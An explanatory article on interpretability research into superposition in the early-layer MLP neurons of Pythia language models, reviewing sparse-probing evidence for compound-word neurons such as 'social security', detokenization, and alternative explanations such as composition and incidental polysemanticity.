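# Superposition in the early-layer neurons of Pythia language models: the evidence from sparse probing

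## Background: tokens, neurons and the idea of superposition

Superposition is a proposed explanation of how a neural network can keep track of more features of its input than it has neurons. The proposal is that many features share the same neurons instead of each having its own. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2023) reported evidence of this in seven language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Single neurons in the early layers responded to many unrelated word combinations, but the outputs of a few such neurons, added together, identified one combination, such as "social security", almost perfectly.

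All seven models belong to Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues built the family for this sort of study (*Pythia*, 2023). They trained models of eight sizes, up to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order, using The Pile, a large public collection of English text. Differences between small and large Pythia models should therefore come from size, not training data. Gurnee and colleagues used the preliminary release, where the control was a little looser because three of their seven models (160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters) processed 4 million tokens per training step while the others processed 2 million. Biderman and colleagues later retrained the family with uniform settings, reran their own analyses and found no significant change, though those analyses concerned things like memorization and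 gender bias, not neurons.

### Why tokens are awkward units

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer first divides the text into these tokens, mostly leaving common words whole and splitting rare ones.

Tokens often don't match units of meaning. "Social security" is two tokens, but the phrase's meaning has little to do with what "social" and "security" mean separately. Spacing also affects how words are split. "Harvard" is a single token when a space comes before it, but without the space it becomes "Har" and "vard", neither of which means much. The network then has to make the two-token form equivalent to the single token before it can use what it has learned about Harvard.

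### Inside one MLP block

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream, a running total at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, which many papers call the feedforward network). Attention carries information from earlier positions to the current one, while the MLP works on each position separately. The MLP blocks together hold about two thirds of the model's parameters.

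Leaving attention aside, Gurnee and colleagues write the effect of the MLP block in layer $\ell$ on the residual stream $h$ at position $t$ as

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + W_{\text{proj}}\,\sigma\left(W_{\text{fc}}\,\gamma(h_t^{(\ell-1)}) + b_{\text{fc}}\right) + b_{\text{proj}}$$

The block first normalizes the scale of the current residual stream ($\gamma$). It multiplies the result by a matrix of input weights, $W_{\text{fc}}$, and adds a bias, $b_{\text{fc}}$, which yields one number per neuron. It then applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each number separately. The outputs of $\sigma$ are the neuron activations, and "neuron" here always means one of these. Finally, the block multiplies the activations by output weights, $W_{\text{proj}}$, adds a second bias and writes the result back into the residual stream.

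In Pythia, $\sigma$ is the GELU function, which is close to $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(1.7x)$. It passes large positive numbers through almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. This lets a neuron respond to a combination of inputs without responding to each input alone, which a purely linear step cannot do. For example, a neuron could use the simpler function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, to compute $\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$, where $x$ is 1 if the previous token was "social" and 0 otherwise, and $y$ is 1 if the current token is "security" and 0 otherwise. The neuron outputs 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise.

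The nonlinearity is also the reason to look at single neurons. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, explains why by considering rotations of a representation. The operations that read from and write to the residual stream are linear, so one could rotate its coordinates, undo the rotation in the next set of weights, and get a model that behaves identically. The architecture therefore gives no reason to expect any particular coordinate of the residual stream to be meaningful. This doesn't hold in the MLP block, because GELU acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would change its output. The neurons therefore form what interpretability researchers call a privileged basis, a set of coordinates that the architecture singles out. That makes it plausible, but not guaranteed, that features line up with neurons.

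Pythia runs each layer's attention and MLP blocks in parallel on the same input, whereas in the older, sequential arrangement the MLP block reads the residual stream after the same layer's attention has written to it. The MLP block in layer 0, the first layer, therefore has information only about the current token. At "security", it has no information about whether "social" came before. Layer 1 is the first layer whose neurons can detect a bigram, a specific pair of consecutive tokens.

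### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Gurnee and colleagues use "feature" to mean a property of the input that most people would recognise, such as the text being in French or the current token completing the phrase "social security", though they concede that the field has no agreed definition. A monosemantic neuron responds to exactly one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. Elhage and colleagues describe a polysemantic neuron from work on image models that responded to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. Telling the two types apart is partly a matter of judgement, because nobody has a formal test for when stimuli are related enough to count as one feature. A neuron that fires for knives, forks and spoons, for example, presumably responds to a single feature, cutlery.

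A feature has a distributed representation when it corresponds to a combination of neurons instead of a single one. The combination can range from two neurons to most of the layer.

Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, or, for an MLP block, than it has neurons. The features then interfere with each other. In a layer of two neurons, the directions of three features cannot all be at right angles to each other, so the presence of one feature can produce a weak false reading of another in a later layer.

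People often confuse polysemanticity with superposition, but observing the first does not establish the second. Polysemanticity can be observed in a single neuron, while superposition is a claim about a whole layer. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features. The first feature raises neuron A by 2 and neuron B by 1, and the second raises A by 1 and B by 2. Because the features don't line up with the neurons, both neurons are polysemantic and both features have distributed representations. But the features are not in superposition, since there are only as many features as neurons and a later layer can work out exactly how much of each feature is present from the two activations.

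If a layer responds to far more features than it has neurons, the average neuron must respond to more than one. Even then, each feature may be represented by a single neuron rather than spread across several. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons, each of which represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. The neurons together represent 200 features, and the surrounding text shows which of its two features a neuron is representing. The researchers acknowledge that showing superposition conclusively requires identifying more features than neurons.

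Elhage and colleagues treated polysemanticity as an observation and superposition as a hypothesis to explain it. In 2022 they acknowledged that researchers had adopted the hypothesis mostly because it seemed more compelling than the alternatives, and that there was little evidence for it.

Superposition can occur in how a model stores features or in how it computes them. The residual stream may store many features in compressed form after earlier layers have computed them. Neurons in an MLP block have to compute the features themselves, and superposition there means computing more features than there are neurons. Gurnee and colleagues call this computational superposition and say it is less well understood than storage, because the nonlinearity adds interference that is hard to predict. Their result about "social security" concerns computational superposition.

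### Detokenization

If tokens are awkward units, we would expect a model to convert them into better ones early on. Elhage and colleagues proposed that many early-layer neurons do this, and named the process detokenization. They had replaced the usual nonlinearity with their own softmax linear unit to make neurons easier to interpret. In the early layers of the resulting models, they found a neuron that fired on the "ing" of "Trending", which the tokenizer had split into "Trend" and "ing". Three other neurons responded to the token "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans.

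They rightly called all this very preliminary. They had made almost no progress with early neurons in ordinary models, so their examples came from an architecture designed to make neurons easier to interpret. They also judged neurons by the text that activated them most strongly, and later warned that a neuron with a single meaning at high activation may have others at lower activation. Still, the proposal gave Gurnee and colleagues a place to look for superposition, because there might be far too many common word combinations for each to have its own neuron.

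Later work supports the idea that models do this job and adds detail on how. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, ran most of their tests on Llama2-7B, a 32-layer model from Meta. They first tested whether the model's internal state distinguishes real words from nonwords. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens, made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, and trained a simple classifier on the hidden state (the residual stream) at the last token. Accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers, rose between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% in layer 13. It reached only 61% at the second-to-last token, so the signal depends on the word being complete and not merely on tokens that often occur together.

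Next they took the hidden state at the last token of a multi-token word and inserted it, as a single vector, into a new prompt designed to make the model repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model reproduced the whole word in 64% of cases, though it had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6% of the words, the model failed to reproduce the word with a vector from any layer.

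Their most direct evidence about MLP blocks comes from an intervention. They split words like "eating", normally one token, into "eat" and "ing", and found that the hidden state at "ing" came to match the model's vector for the full word in 85% of cases. When they deleted the MLP outputs that carried the full word, which occurred in only about 5% of layers, the figure fell to 18%. Deleting an equal number of random MLP outputs made almost no difference. Attention seems to prepare for this step. In two-token words, the second token attends heavily to the first in the first two or three layers and very little after that.

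*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) extends this sequence to twelve models from eight families. According to the paper, attention writes a signal about the preceding pieces of the word, and the MLP block then combines that signal with the current token, much like the neuron that adds "social" to "security". But the tests cover only words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, and the paper leaves open whether words that naturally span several tokens go through the same mechanism. Neither study is about two-word phrases, and Kaplan and colleagues find that the process continues well into the middle layers, so it is "early" only in a loose sense.

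A different sort of evidence comes from engineering. If early layers use some of their capacity to recognise common runs of tokens, then a model that can look those runs up should have that capacity free for other work. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Peking University, introduces a lookup memory called Engram. At each position, Engram takes the last two and the last three tokens, converts each run into addresses in a large table, and fetches the vectors stored there. A gate then compares the result with the residual stream and suppresses it if it doesn't fit the context. The table is too small to give every possible run its own entry, so different runs share entries, and Engram uses eight separate addressing schemes per run length to limit the damage from collisions. This is similar to the way features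 share neurons in superposition, except that engineers designed the sharing in Engram.

Cheng and colleagues compared a model with Engram to one without it, matching total parameters (26.7 billion), parameters used per token and training data. The Engram model scored 55.9 against 50.9 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and 60.4 against 57.4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. At the ends of names, the internal states in layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those in roughly layer 12 of the other model. The gate tended to open at the last token of a familiar phrase, such as "Alexander the Great" or "By the way".

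They also tested the memory at different depths. In a smaller, 12-layer model, a single module worked best at layer 2 and did worse the deeper they put it. They count layers from one, so layer 2 comes after a single round of attention, the same depth at which a Pythia neuron can first detect a bigram. DeepSeek later used Engram in the model described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), where it has 196 billion parameters and covers runs of two to four tokens. The first module is again in the second layer, but the stated reason is to balance memory use during training, so the comparison across layers is better evidence for placing the memory early.

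This evidence is indirect, because a model can benefit from a lookup table without having built the same table itself. Some of Engram's benefit also comes from storing facts, not just identifying phrases. When Cheng and colleagues switched off the memory in the trained model, the model kept 93% of its performance on C3, a reading comprehension test, but only 29% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. Identifying phrases and recalling facts may be hard to separate in ordinary models too. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a neuron that detects "Eiffel Tower" could, in the same step, write into the residual stream that the tower is in Paris.

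## How sparse probes found the compound-word neurons

To find neurons that detect phrases, Gurnee and colleagues needed phrases whose meaning depends on the combination of words. They started with the thousand most common alphabetical bigrams in the test portion of The Pile. They kept a pair only if each word predicted the other with probability below 0.3, since otherwise recognising one word would nearly be enough to identify the pair. From the remaining pairs they chose by hand 21 compound words that mean something quite different from their parts, including "social security", "prime factors", "living room", "blood pressure" and "credit card". The selection by hand can't have been very strict, because the list also includes "clinical trials" and "human rights".

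For each compound XY, they then collected sequences of 24 tokens from The Pile. They aimed for 2,000 sequences ending in XY, 4,000 ending in X followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending in Y preceded by a different word. For "social security", the last two groups would include sequences ending in "social media" and "national security", respectively. The dataset has 167,959 sequences, but 21 complete sets would have 210,000, so some compounds must have fewer sequences than planned.

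The task was to decide, from the neuron activations at the last token alone, whether a sequence ended in the compound. The near misses test whether a neuron responds to the combination of words, since a neuron that fired at every "security" would fire on all 2,000 true cases but also on 4,000 false ones. However, every sequence in the dataset ends in a pair containing at least one of the two words, so a neuron could get a perfect score and still respond to thousands of unrelated phrases.

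### The probe

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations to test whether some property of the input can be read from them. An ordinary probe uses the whole layer and can reach high accuracy by combining weak signals from thousands of neurons, so its accuracy is little help in locating the feature. A sparse probe uses at most $k$ neurons. When $k$ is small, the probe's accuracy helps locate the feature, and the probe has little capacity to compute the feature itself.

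The hard part is choosing the neurons. Each layer of Pythia-1B has 8,192 of them, which gives about 92 billion possible sets of three. The simplest method scores each neuron $j$ by how much its average activation differs between true and false cases:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} a_{ij} - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N} a_{ij}$$

Here $P$ is the set of sequences that end in the compound, $N$ is the set of those that don't, and $a_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron $j$ on sequence $i$. The researchers keep the $k$ neurons with the highest scores and fit a logistic regression to them, which gives each neuron a weight and sets a threshold for the weighted sum. They then test the probe on sequences that weren't used to fit it.

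This method scores neurons one at a time, so it can miss a set that works well only in combination. Gurnee and colleagues proposed two alternatives. Adaptive thresholding fits a probe to many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, and repeats until $k$ remain. Optimal sparse probing searches for the best set and can prove that no other set is better, but only for small $k$. Even then, they had to limit the search to the 50 highest-scoring neurons and stop it after a minute, often before the proof was complete.

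They judged probes mainly by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of detections that are right) and recall (the share of true cases detected):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The neuron that fires on every "security" has a recall of 1 and a precision of one third on a complete set, so its F1 score is 0.5.

A single randomly chosen neuron scored 0.573 on average across all features and models, using the best layer for each. A single selected neuron scored about 0.83, and eight selected neurons scored about 0.9. These averages cover more than a hundred features, including programming languages and parts of speech, so they don't measure performance on compound words specifically. The choice of method hardly affected the scores. With three neurons, the simple difference in averages scored 0.867 and took 0.3 seconds,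 while optimal sparse probing scored 0.876 and took 53 seconds.

### One neuron, many phrases

For each of the 21 compounds, Gurnee and colleagues found many individual neurons that each separated it almost perfectly from its near misses. This evidence alone does not show that the model has a neuron dedicated to each compound, such as "social security" or "prime factors".

This conclusion did not hold when the same neurons were tested on a much wider range of text, where they fired for a huge variety of unrelated n-grams. The main example is neuron 111 in layer 1 of Pythia-70M, the smallest model. It responds to "factors" after "prime", but also to the end of "International Coven" and to many other unrelated fragments. Its activation alone doesn't give later layers enough information to distinguish these phrases.

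Researchers usually interpret a neuron by looking at the examples that activate it most, but this can be badly misleading, as it is for neuron 111. Across 10 billion tokens of The Pile, 16 of its top 20 examples were the "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). Someone who looked only at those would mistake it for a neuron that detects a piece of German vocabulary.

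The researchers may have chosen neuron 111 to make the point because it is unusually messy, but they also show similar behaviour for neuron 0 in layer 1 of all seven models. Neuron numbering is arbitrary, so this is closer to a random sample, although a small one. Gurnee published lists of relevant neurons in the code repository *wesg52/sparse-probing*, but they apply to the preliminary Pythia release, so neuron 111 in the current Pythia-70M is probably a different neuron.

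### Three neurons added together

Gurnee and colleagues examined three neurons in the same layer that respond to "social security". Each activates much more on this phrase than on pairs containing just one of the two words. But each also responds to many other things, some more strongly than to "social security", so no threshold on any one of the three would isolate the phrase.

Adding the three neurons' activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination observed. This works because an unrelated phrase that strongly activates one of the neurons rarely activates the other two. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives similar examples for all 21 compounds from layers 1 to 3 of Pythia-1B, so the result isn't limited to one phrase. The model could use such a sum, because the output weights of an MLP block already form weighted sums of its neurons' activations.

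The researchers believed this was the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model. But, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also points out, they didn't try to show that a layer has more features than neurons. They identified 21 compounds, while a layer has 2,048 neurons in Pythia-70M and 8,192 in Pythia-1B.

They reply that the number of features is obviously large. Text contains an enormous number of meaningful phrases and names, and they think GPT-3, a much larger model from OpenAI, has probably learned about more people than it has neurons (roughly 5 million). If so, there must be more features than neurons to detect them. This is plausible, but the argument is about a different model as a whole, and it doesn't measure how many features one layer of Pythia has.

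### Could the features just be rotated?

Perhaps the layer has no more features than neurons, but the features don't align with individual neurons, as in the earlier two-neuron example. A sum of several neurons' activations could then still recover a feature.

To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared individual neurons with random mixtures of all the neurons in the same layer, which they made by multiplying the activations by a random square matrix. From each set, they took the 100 neurons or mixtures with the largest difference in average activation, trained a separate probe on each, and compared the best 50. They did this for the compound words in layers 1 to 4 of Pythia-1B and averaged the results over five random matrices.

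The real neurons predicted the compounds better than the random mixtures did. If the model had placed its features in arbitrary directions, the real neurons should have had no advantage. Other work also suggests that neurons are reasonable units of description. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for features as sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to break activations into simpler parts.

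One to five neurons usually stood out for each compound, but the rest of the top 50 still had high F1 scores. The researchers suggest that a model may use more neurons than it needs to separate true cases from false ones, because a wider gap between them leaves less noise for later layers. When they added neurons to a probe one at a time, its error fell steadily up to a certain number of neurons and then levelled off. They think this number may indicate how many neurons the model uses for the compound.

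I find the case against an arbitrary rotation fairly convincing.

The comparison provides less evidence about whether features outnumber neurons, though, because a layer with no more features than neurons could pass the same test if each feature used a handful of neurons. The task was also easy, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, since the probes only had to tell a compound from pairs that share a word with it. They suspect that this understates the advantage of real neurons, because random mixtures may also pick up clues from the surrounding text.

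### Could the neurons stand for simpler features?

Another possibility is composition, in which several neurons each represent a simpler feature and the phrase is their overlap. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) distinguishes this from superposition as a different way of spreading information over many neurons. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player, which a model could represent with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for playing soccer. A probe with one neuron would do badly and a probe with three would do well, the same pattern that superposition produces.

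The three neurons mostly stay inactive on near misses, where only one word of "social security" is present. This is evidence against the simplest explanation without superposition, in which one neuron responds to "social" and another to "security". The sum of those two neurons would be 2 when both words are present and at most 1 otherwise, which would be enough to separate the phrase perfectly.

A subtler version is harder to exclude. The three neurons might represent things like government programs, retirement and American politics, which overlap at "social security". Their many unrelated triggers make this unlikely, but a person may fail to see what a set of phrases has in common. Gurnee and colleagues accept that sparse probes can't easily separate the two explanations. If a feature is a union of narrower ones, such as athletes in different sports, one can check whether only one of the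 neurons fires at a time. This check doesn't work for overlaps, where all the neurons should fire together. Gurnee and colleagues also leave aside composition across several layers, which they think almost certainly happens.

### Would an untrained network look the same?

A network with random weights also mixes its inputs, so some of this pattern might appear without any learning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) report related evidence in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model then described what each autoencoder unit responded to, and the researchers tested how well the description predicted the unit's activity. In many settings the descriptions scored about as well for random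 models as for trained ones, though the gap was wider in small models such as Pythia-70M.

This doesn't carry over directly to the compound words. Heap and colleagues studied the residual stream, not MLP neurons, and didn't test sparse probes or word pairs. The units from random models also tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, and unlike those from trained models, they didn't become more complex in later layers. A unit that responds only to the token "security" would fail on the near misses.

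Their work does weaken one part of the evidence, because they note that individual neurons in a random network may well be polysemantic. The jumble of phrases that activates neuron 111 is therefore not by itself a sign of anything learned. The sensitivity to both words and the clean separation after adding three neurons are stronger evidence. Running the same probes on an untrained Pythia would show how much of these two results comes from training. Gurnee and colleagues' random controls all use neurons, or mixtures of neurons, from trained models.

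### Does the model use these neurons?

Probes show what information is present in a layer, but not whether the model uses it. The standard way to check is ablation, which means switching a neuron off and seeing what changes. Gurnee and colleagues did this for context neurons, which respond to a whole type of text, such as French or code written in Go. In Pythia-70M, setting one French neuron to zero raised the model's prediction error on French text by 8% on average and left its error on other text almost unchanged.

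"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" does not report ablations of the compound-word neurons, so there is no direct evidence that later layers read the sum of the three "social security" neurons, or that the model would handle the phrase worse without them. We can't assume that it would, because in the same paper, ablating single neurons that predicted facts about people, such as their occupation, had very little effect on the model's ability to answer questions about those facts.

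### An attempt to read the mechanism

Neel Nanda, one of the paper's authors, later wrote with colleagues at Google DeepMind that the paper "fell short of a real mechanistic analysis" of neurons. They tried to supply one in *Fact Finding*, a series of five posts (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023). They chose a task in which a model has to combine two tokens to look something up. Given an athlete's name, such as Michael Jordan, Pythia-2.8B has to produce the athlete's sport. They used 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football.

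When an athlete's name is two tokens, attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the first name to the position of the surname, and the MLP blocks in layers 2 to 6 turn the combination into the athlete's sport. A reduced model with nearly everything else removed still got the sport right for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

In the third post, the Google DeepMind team tested a hypothesis very close to the picture of shared neurons, in which each neuron detects the names of many athletes, each athlete activates many neurons, and the outputs of those neurons add up to the right facts. A neuron shared by Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also fire for the unknown name Tim Jordan, but this noise would average out over many neurons. The team called this process single-step detokenization because the neurons would convert raw tokens directly into facts.

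The hypothesis that all the neurons work directly from the tokens failed every test the team ran. If it were true, cutting the connections between the five MLP blocks should do little harm, but doing so significantly damaged performance. The same neurons should also matter for every fact about an athlete. When the team ablated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan, they found almost no correlation between the neurons that mattered for one fact and those that mattered for another. The only exception was a moderate correlation between two facts that were both years.

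The last test measured where the combination of the two names takes place. For a first name $A$ and a surname $B$, they calculated

$$E(A, B) - E(\text{not } A, B) - E(A, \text{not } B) + E(\text{not } A, \text{not } B)$$

where $E$ is a neuron's average activation for names of that type. The result is 1 for a neuron that outputs 1 only when both names are present, and 0 for a neuron that just adds up separate responses to each. They then asked how much of this effect arises within the neurons that pass the sport on to later layers. The median was about 23%. Most of the combining had already happened in earlier layers, and these neurons were largely building on it.

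These findings are evidence against the most natural guess about how the model uses compound-word neurons, which is that each neuron combines the two words by itself and the model only has to add up the results. They don't refute the "social security" result, which concerns recognising a phrase in a single layer rather than retrieving a fact over five. The sample of 1,500 athletes is also small for layers with 10,240 neurons each.

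The team also ran something close to the missing test on an untrained network. They measured how far an MLP block's output for a full name differs from a plain sum of the name's two parts. A score of 0% means there is no difference, and 100% means that swapping surnames between two athletes gives results no closer to the originals than arbitrary unknown names would. Most of the trained blocks scored 60 to 70%, while blocks with randomly shuffled weights scored 20 to 40%. Random weights therefore produce some of the effect, but training adds a good deal.

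One neuron, number 6045 in layer 5, has a fairly clear role. It responds more to baseball players than to other athletes, and ablating it raised the model's error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But even this neuron seems to have other triggers, such as the word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links".

The team thought they had mostly failed to work out how these layers function. Their best guess was that the early MLP blocks act as a lookup table for names and phrases, with little further structure to interpret, and they advised others to study what the table produces instead of how it works. In a later review of the project, Nanda called the results "fairly negative".

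## Why word combinations can share neurons, and what else could explain the pattern

Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, which allows about 2.5 billion bigrams. One layer of Pythia-1B has 8,192 neurons, or roughly one for every 300,000 bigrams. Most of these bigrams are nonsense that a model never needs to recognise. But if only one in ten thousand is useful, that still leaves 250,000, or about 30 per neuron in that layer. All the layers of Pythia-1B together have only 131,072 neurons, and there are also longer phrases and names to recognise.

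So a layer that recognised all the useful phrases would have to use each neuron for many of them. Whether this works depends on how much the phrases interfere with each other, and Gurnee and colleagues argue that n-grams interfere unusually little.

### Two kinds of interference

Suppose features A and B share neurons. Alternating interference arises when only one is present, and later layers have to identify which one. Simultaneous interference arises when both are present, and later layers have to distinguish this from A alone at double strength.

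Alternating interference is fairly easy to remove. Suppose a later layer's reading for A is 1 when only A is present and 0.6 when only B is. A neuron can subtract 0.6, multiply by 2.5 and replace anything negative with 0. It then outputs 1 when only A is present and 0 when only B is. But when both are present, the reading is 1.6 and the same neuron outputs 2.5 instead of 1. This error is harder to fix because ReLU and GELU cut off low values but don't limit high ones.

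Rare features seldom cause simultaneous interference. If features A and B occur independently, each at one token in a thousand, one appears without the other about twice in a thousand tokens, but they appear together only once in a million. Gurnee and colleagues point to experiments in which small artificial networks used more superposition as features became rarer. They infer that simultaneous interference is the main limit on superposition.

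Two different n-grams of the same length can't end at the same token, so they never interfere with each other by occurring at once. If the last two tokens are "social security", they can't also be "prime factors". But a layer might also detect features that can occur together with "social security", such as the trigram "the social security" or the text being a legal document.

It also helps that n-grams are binary and mutually exclusive. An n-gram is either present or absent, whereas a continuous feature, such as the height of an object, can have a small value that looks like interference from other features. Gurnee and colleagues cite one set of experiments in which networks rarely fitted more than five continuous features into two dimensions, and another in which networks fitted many more binary features. Those binary features were also mutually exclusive, so it isn't clear which property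 made the difference.

N-grams are also simple to detect. The neuron from earlier that computes $\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$ only has to detect two tokens, and there is a clear gap between its output for the phrase and for everything else. Recognising French, by contrast, means adding up many small clues, and some texts will look slightly French. Gurnee and colleagues expected features like French to get their own neurons, and the French neurons they found seemed to respond only to French, though they stress that this is very hard to prove.

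### How the sum works

In this invented example, three neurons each respond to "social security" and to one other phrase. Each neuron adds 1 if the previous token is "social" and 1 if the current token is "security". It adds 1.5 for each word of its other phrase that is in the right position. Then it subtracts 1 and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative.

| Last two tokens | Neuron 1 (also "prime factors") | Neuron 2 (also "living room") | Neuron 3 (also "credit card") | Sum |
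|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| prime factors | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| living room | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| credit card | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| social factors | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| national security | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every neuron responds more strongly to its other phrase than to "social security", so no threshold on a single neuron isolates "social security", but a threshold of 2.5 on the sum does. As a side effect of sharing, a neuron built this way also fires on mixtures of its two phrases, as the row for "social factors" shows. These false alarms don't accumulate in the sum, because each neuron has a different second phrase.

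The sum fails if another phrase activates too many of the same neurons. A phrase that activated two of the three at strength 2 would reach 4, more than the true phrase's sum. Limiting the overlap between sets avoids this, and 8,192 neurons allow about 11 million sets of three in which no two sets share more than one neuron. A real layer couldn't handle nearly that many phrases, because each neuron would belong to about 4,000 sets and fire on millions of mixtures, but far fewer would be enough.

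### Features on a circle

Gurnee and colleagues also give an idealised construction that fits any number of mutually exclusive features into just two dimensions and recovers them perfectly. Let $x$ be a list of $n$ numbers, with a 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for the rest. A matrix $W$ with $n$ rows and two columns compresses $x$ to two numbers, and a ReLU layer with bias $b$ has to restore it:

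$$x = \text{ReLU}(WW^{T}x + b)$$

The construction places the rows of $W$ at equal distances around a circle of radius $\alpha$. When feature $i$ is present, the reading for feature $j$ before the ReLU is

$$\alpha^2 \cos\left(\frac{2\pi(i-j)}{n}\right) + b$$

The reading for the feature itself has to be 1, so $\alpha^2 + b = 1$. Its nearest neighbours on the circle produce the largest false readings, and these have to be 0, so $\alpha^2\cos(2\pi/n) + b = 0$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

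$$\alpha^2 = \frac{1}{1-\cos(2\pi/n)}, \qquad b = 1-\alpha^2$$

With five features, $\alpha$ is 1.20 and $b$ is −0.45. Before the bias, the feature that is present has a reading of 1.45, its two neighbours 0.45 and the other two −1.17. The bias lowers these to 1, 0 and −1.62, and the ReLU sets the negative values to 0.

This works only if the features are mutually exclusive. If features 1 and 3 are both present, each lowers the other's reading to −0.17, so the ReLU sets both to zero. Feature 2, which lies between them, reads 0.45 even though it is absent. A set of bigrams cannot produce this worst case of simultaneous interference, because no two of them are present at once.

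Adding features to the circle brings neighbours closer together, so separating them requires larger weights and a more negative bias. With eight features, the radius $\alpha$ is 1.85 and the bias $b$ is −2.41, while with a hundred they are 22.5 and −506. For large $n$, $\alpha$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the magnitude of $b$ in proportion to $n^2$.

### The pattern in the weights

The construction predicts that neurons dealing with superposition have large input weights and strongly negative biases. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the length of each neuron's input weight vector by the neuron's bias in all seven models. The products were more strongly negative in the early layers, as predicted, and the researchers concluded that roughly the first quarter of MLP layers use much more superposition than the rest.

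In the construction, the paper mistakenly gives the formula for $b$ alone as the formula for this product. The correct product is even more negative (about −0.54, −4.5 and −11,400 for the three cases above), so the mistake doesn't affect the prediction.

A bigger problem is that the construction has as many ReLU neurons as features. It shows how a model could store many features in a narrow residual stream and read them out again, but it doesn't show how a few neurons could compute many features. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect the same clean-up of interference to apply when there are fewer neurons than features. They call the weight pattern suggestive evidence and say that something other than superposition might explain it.

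The weight pattern could also arise if each neuron detects only its own phrase. A neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$ detects one phrase and has a negative bias. If later layers need a stronger signal, the weights and the bias have to grow together, as in $\text{ReLU}(10x + 10y - 10)$. A layer of such neurons would have large weights and negative biases without any sharing. The pattern is therefore better evidence that early layers detect rare combinations than that they detect them in superposition.

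### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can respond to seemingly unrelated things even when its layer has more than enough neurons to give each feature its own. Suppose a small network has to multiply two numbers, $x$ and $y$. One natural way is to compute $(x+y)^2/4 - (x-y)^2/4$, which requires some neurons that respond to the sum $x + y$. Someone who varied one input at a time would find that these neurons fire when $x$ is large and also when $y$ is large, and might call them polysemantic, even though the network has only two inputs to represent.

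The neuron may also respond to a single concept that the observer doesn't have. Someone who had never heard of entropy would think a neuron that tracked it responded to two unrelated things, gases warming up and gases mixing. We can't rule out by inspection that some concept joins "prime factors" to "International Coven", though it is hard to imagine one.

A neuron can also seem to mix concepts that only share a word. For example, one that fires on both senses of "bank" may just be responding to the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that measures of polysemanticity don't distinguish this from a real mixture of concepts, and that earlier work hadn't checked for it. The near misses in the compound-word experiment guard against the simplest form of this problem.

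Another possibility is a dense code, in which each neuron carries one digit of an arbitrary number that identifies the phrase. Thirty-two neurons that are each either on or off have over 4 billion possible combined states, enough to give every bigram its own. Each neuron would fire on about half of all phrases, so it would look highly polysemantic. But a dense code is unlikely, because three such neurons could only narrow the options to about one phrase in eight, whereas three real neurons isolated "social security" almost perfectly.

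### Sharing by accident

Neurons may also end up with several features because of how training starts. Lecomte and colleagues showed this with theory and experiments in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, and an earlier report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism. The weights are random at the start of training, so each feature happens to correlate slightly more with one neuron than with the others, and training strengthens this link. If there is also pressure to keep most activations at zero, that neuron eventually becomes the only one that represents the feature.

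Two features can have the same leading neuron by chance. With $m$ neurons, any given pair collides in this way with probability $1/m$, and $n$ features form about $n^2/2$ pairs, so the expected number of collisions is about $n^2/(2m)$. A thousand features in a layer of 8,192 neurons would produce about 60 collisions, even though there are eight neurons per feature. In the experiments, a steady fraction of collisions left a neuron with two features at the end of training. Adding neurons is an inefficient way to prevent collisions, because they become rare only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features.

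A commenter on the report objected that the artificial data never contained two features at once, and predicted that the effect would shrink or vanish if it did. This is a reasonable worry for most features, but not for bigrams, because they never occur together.

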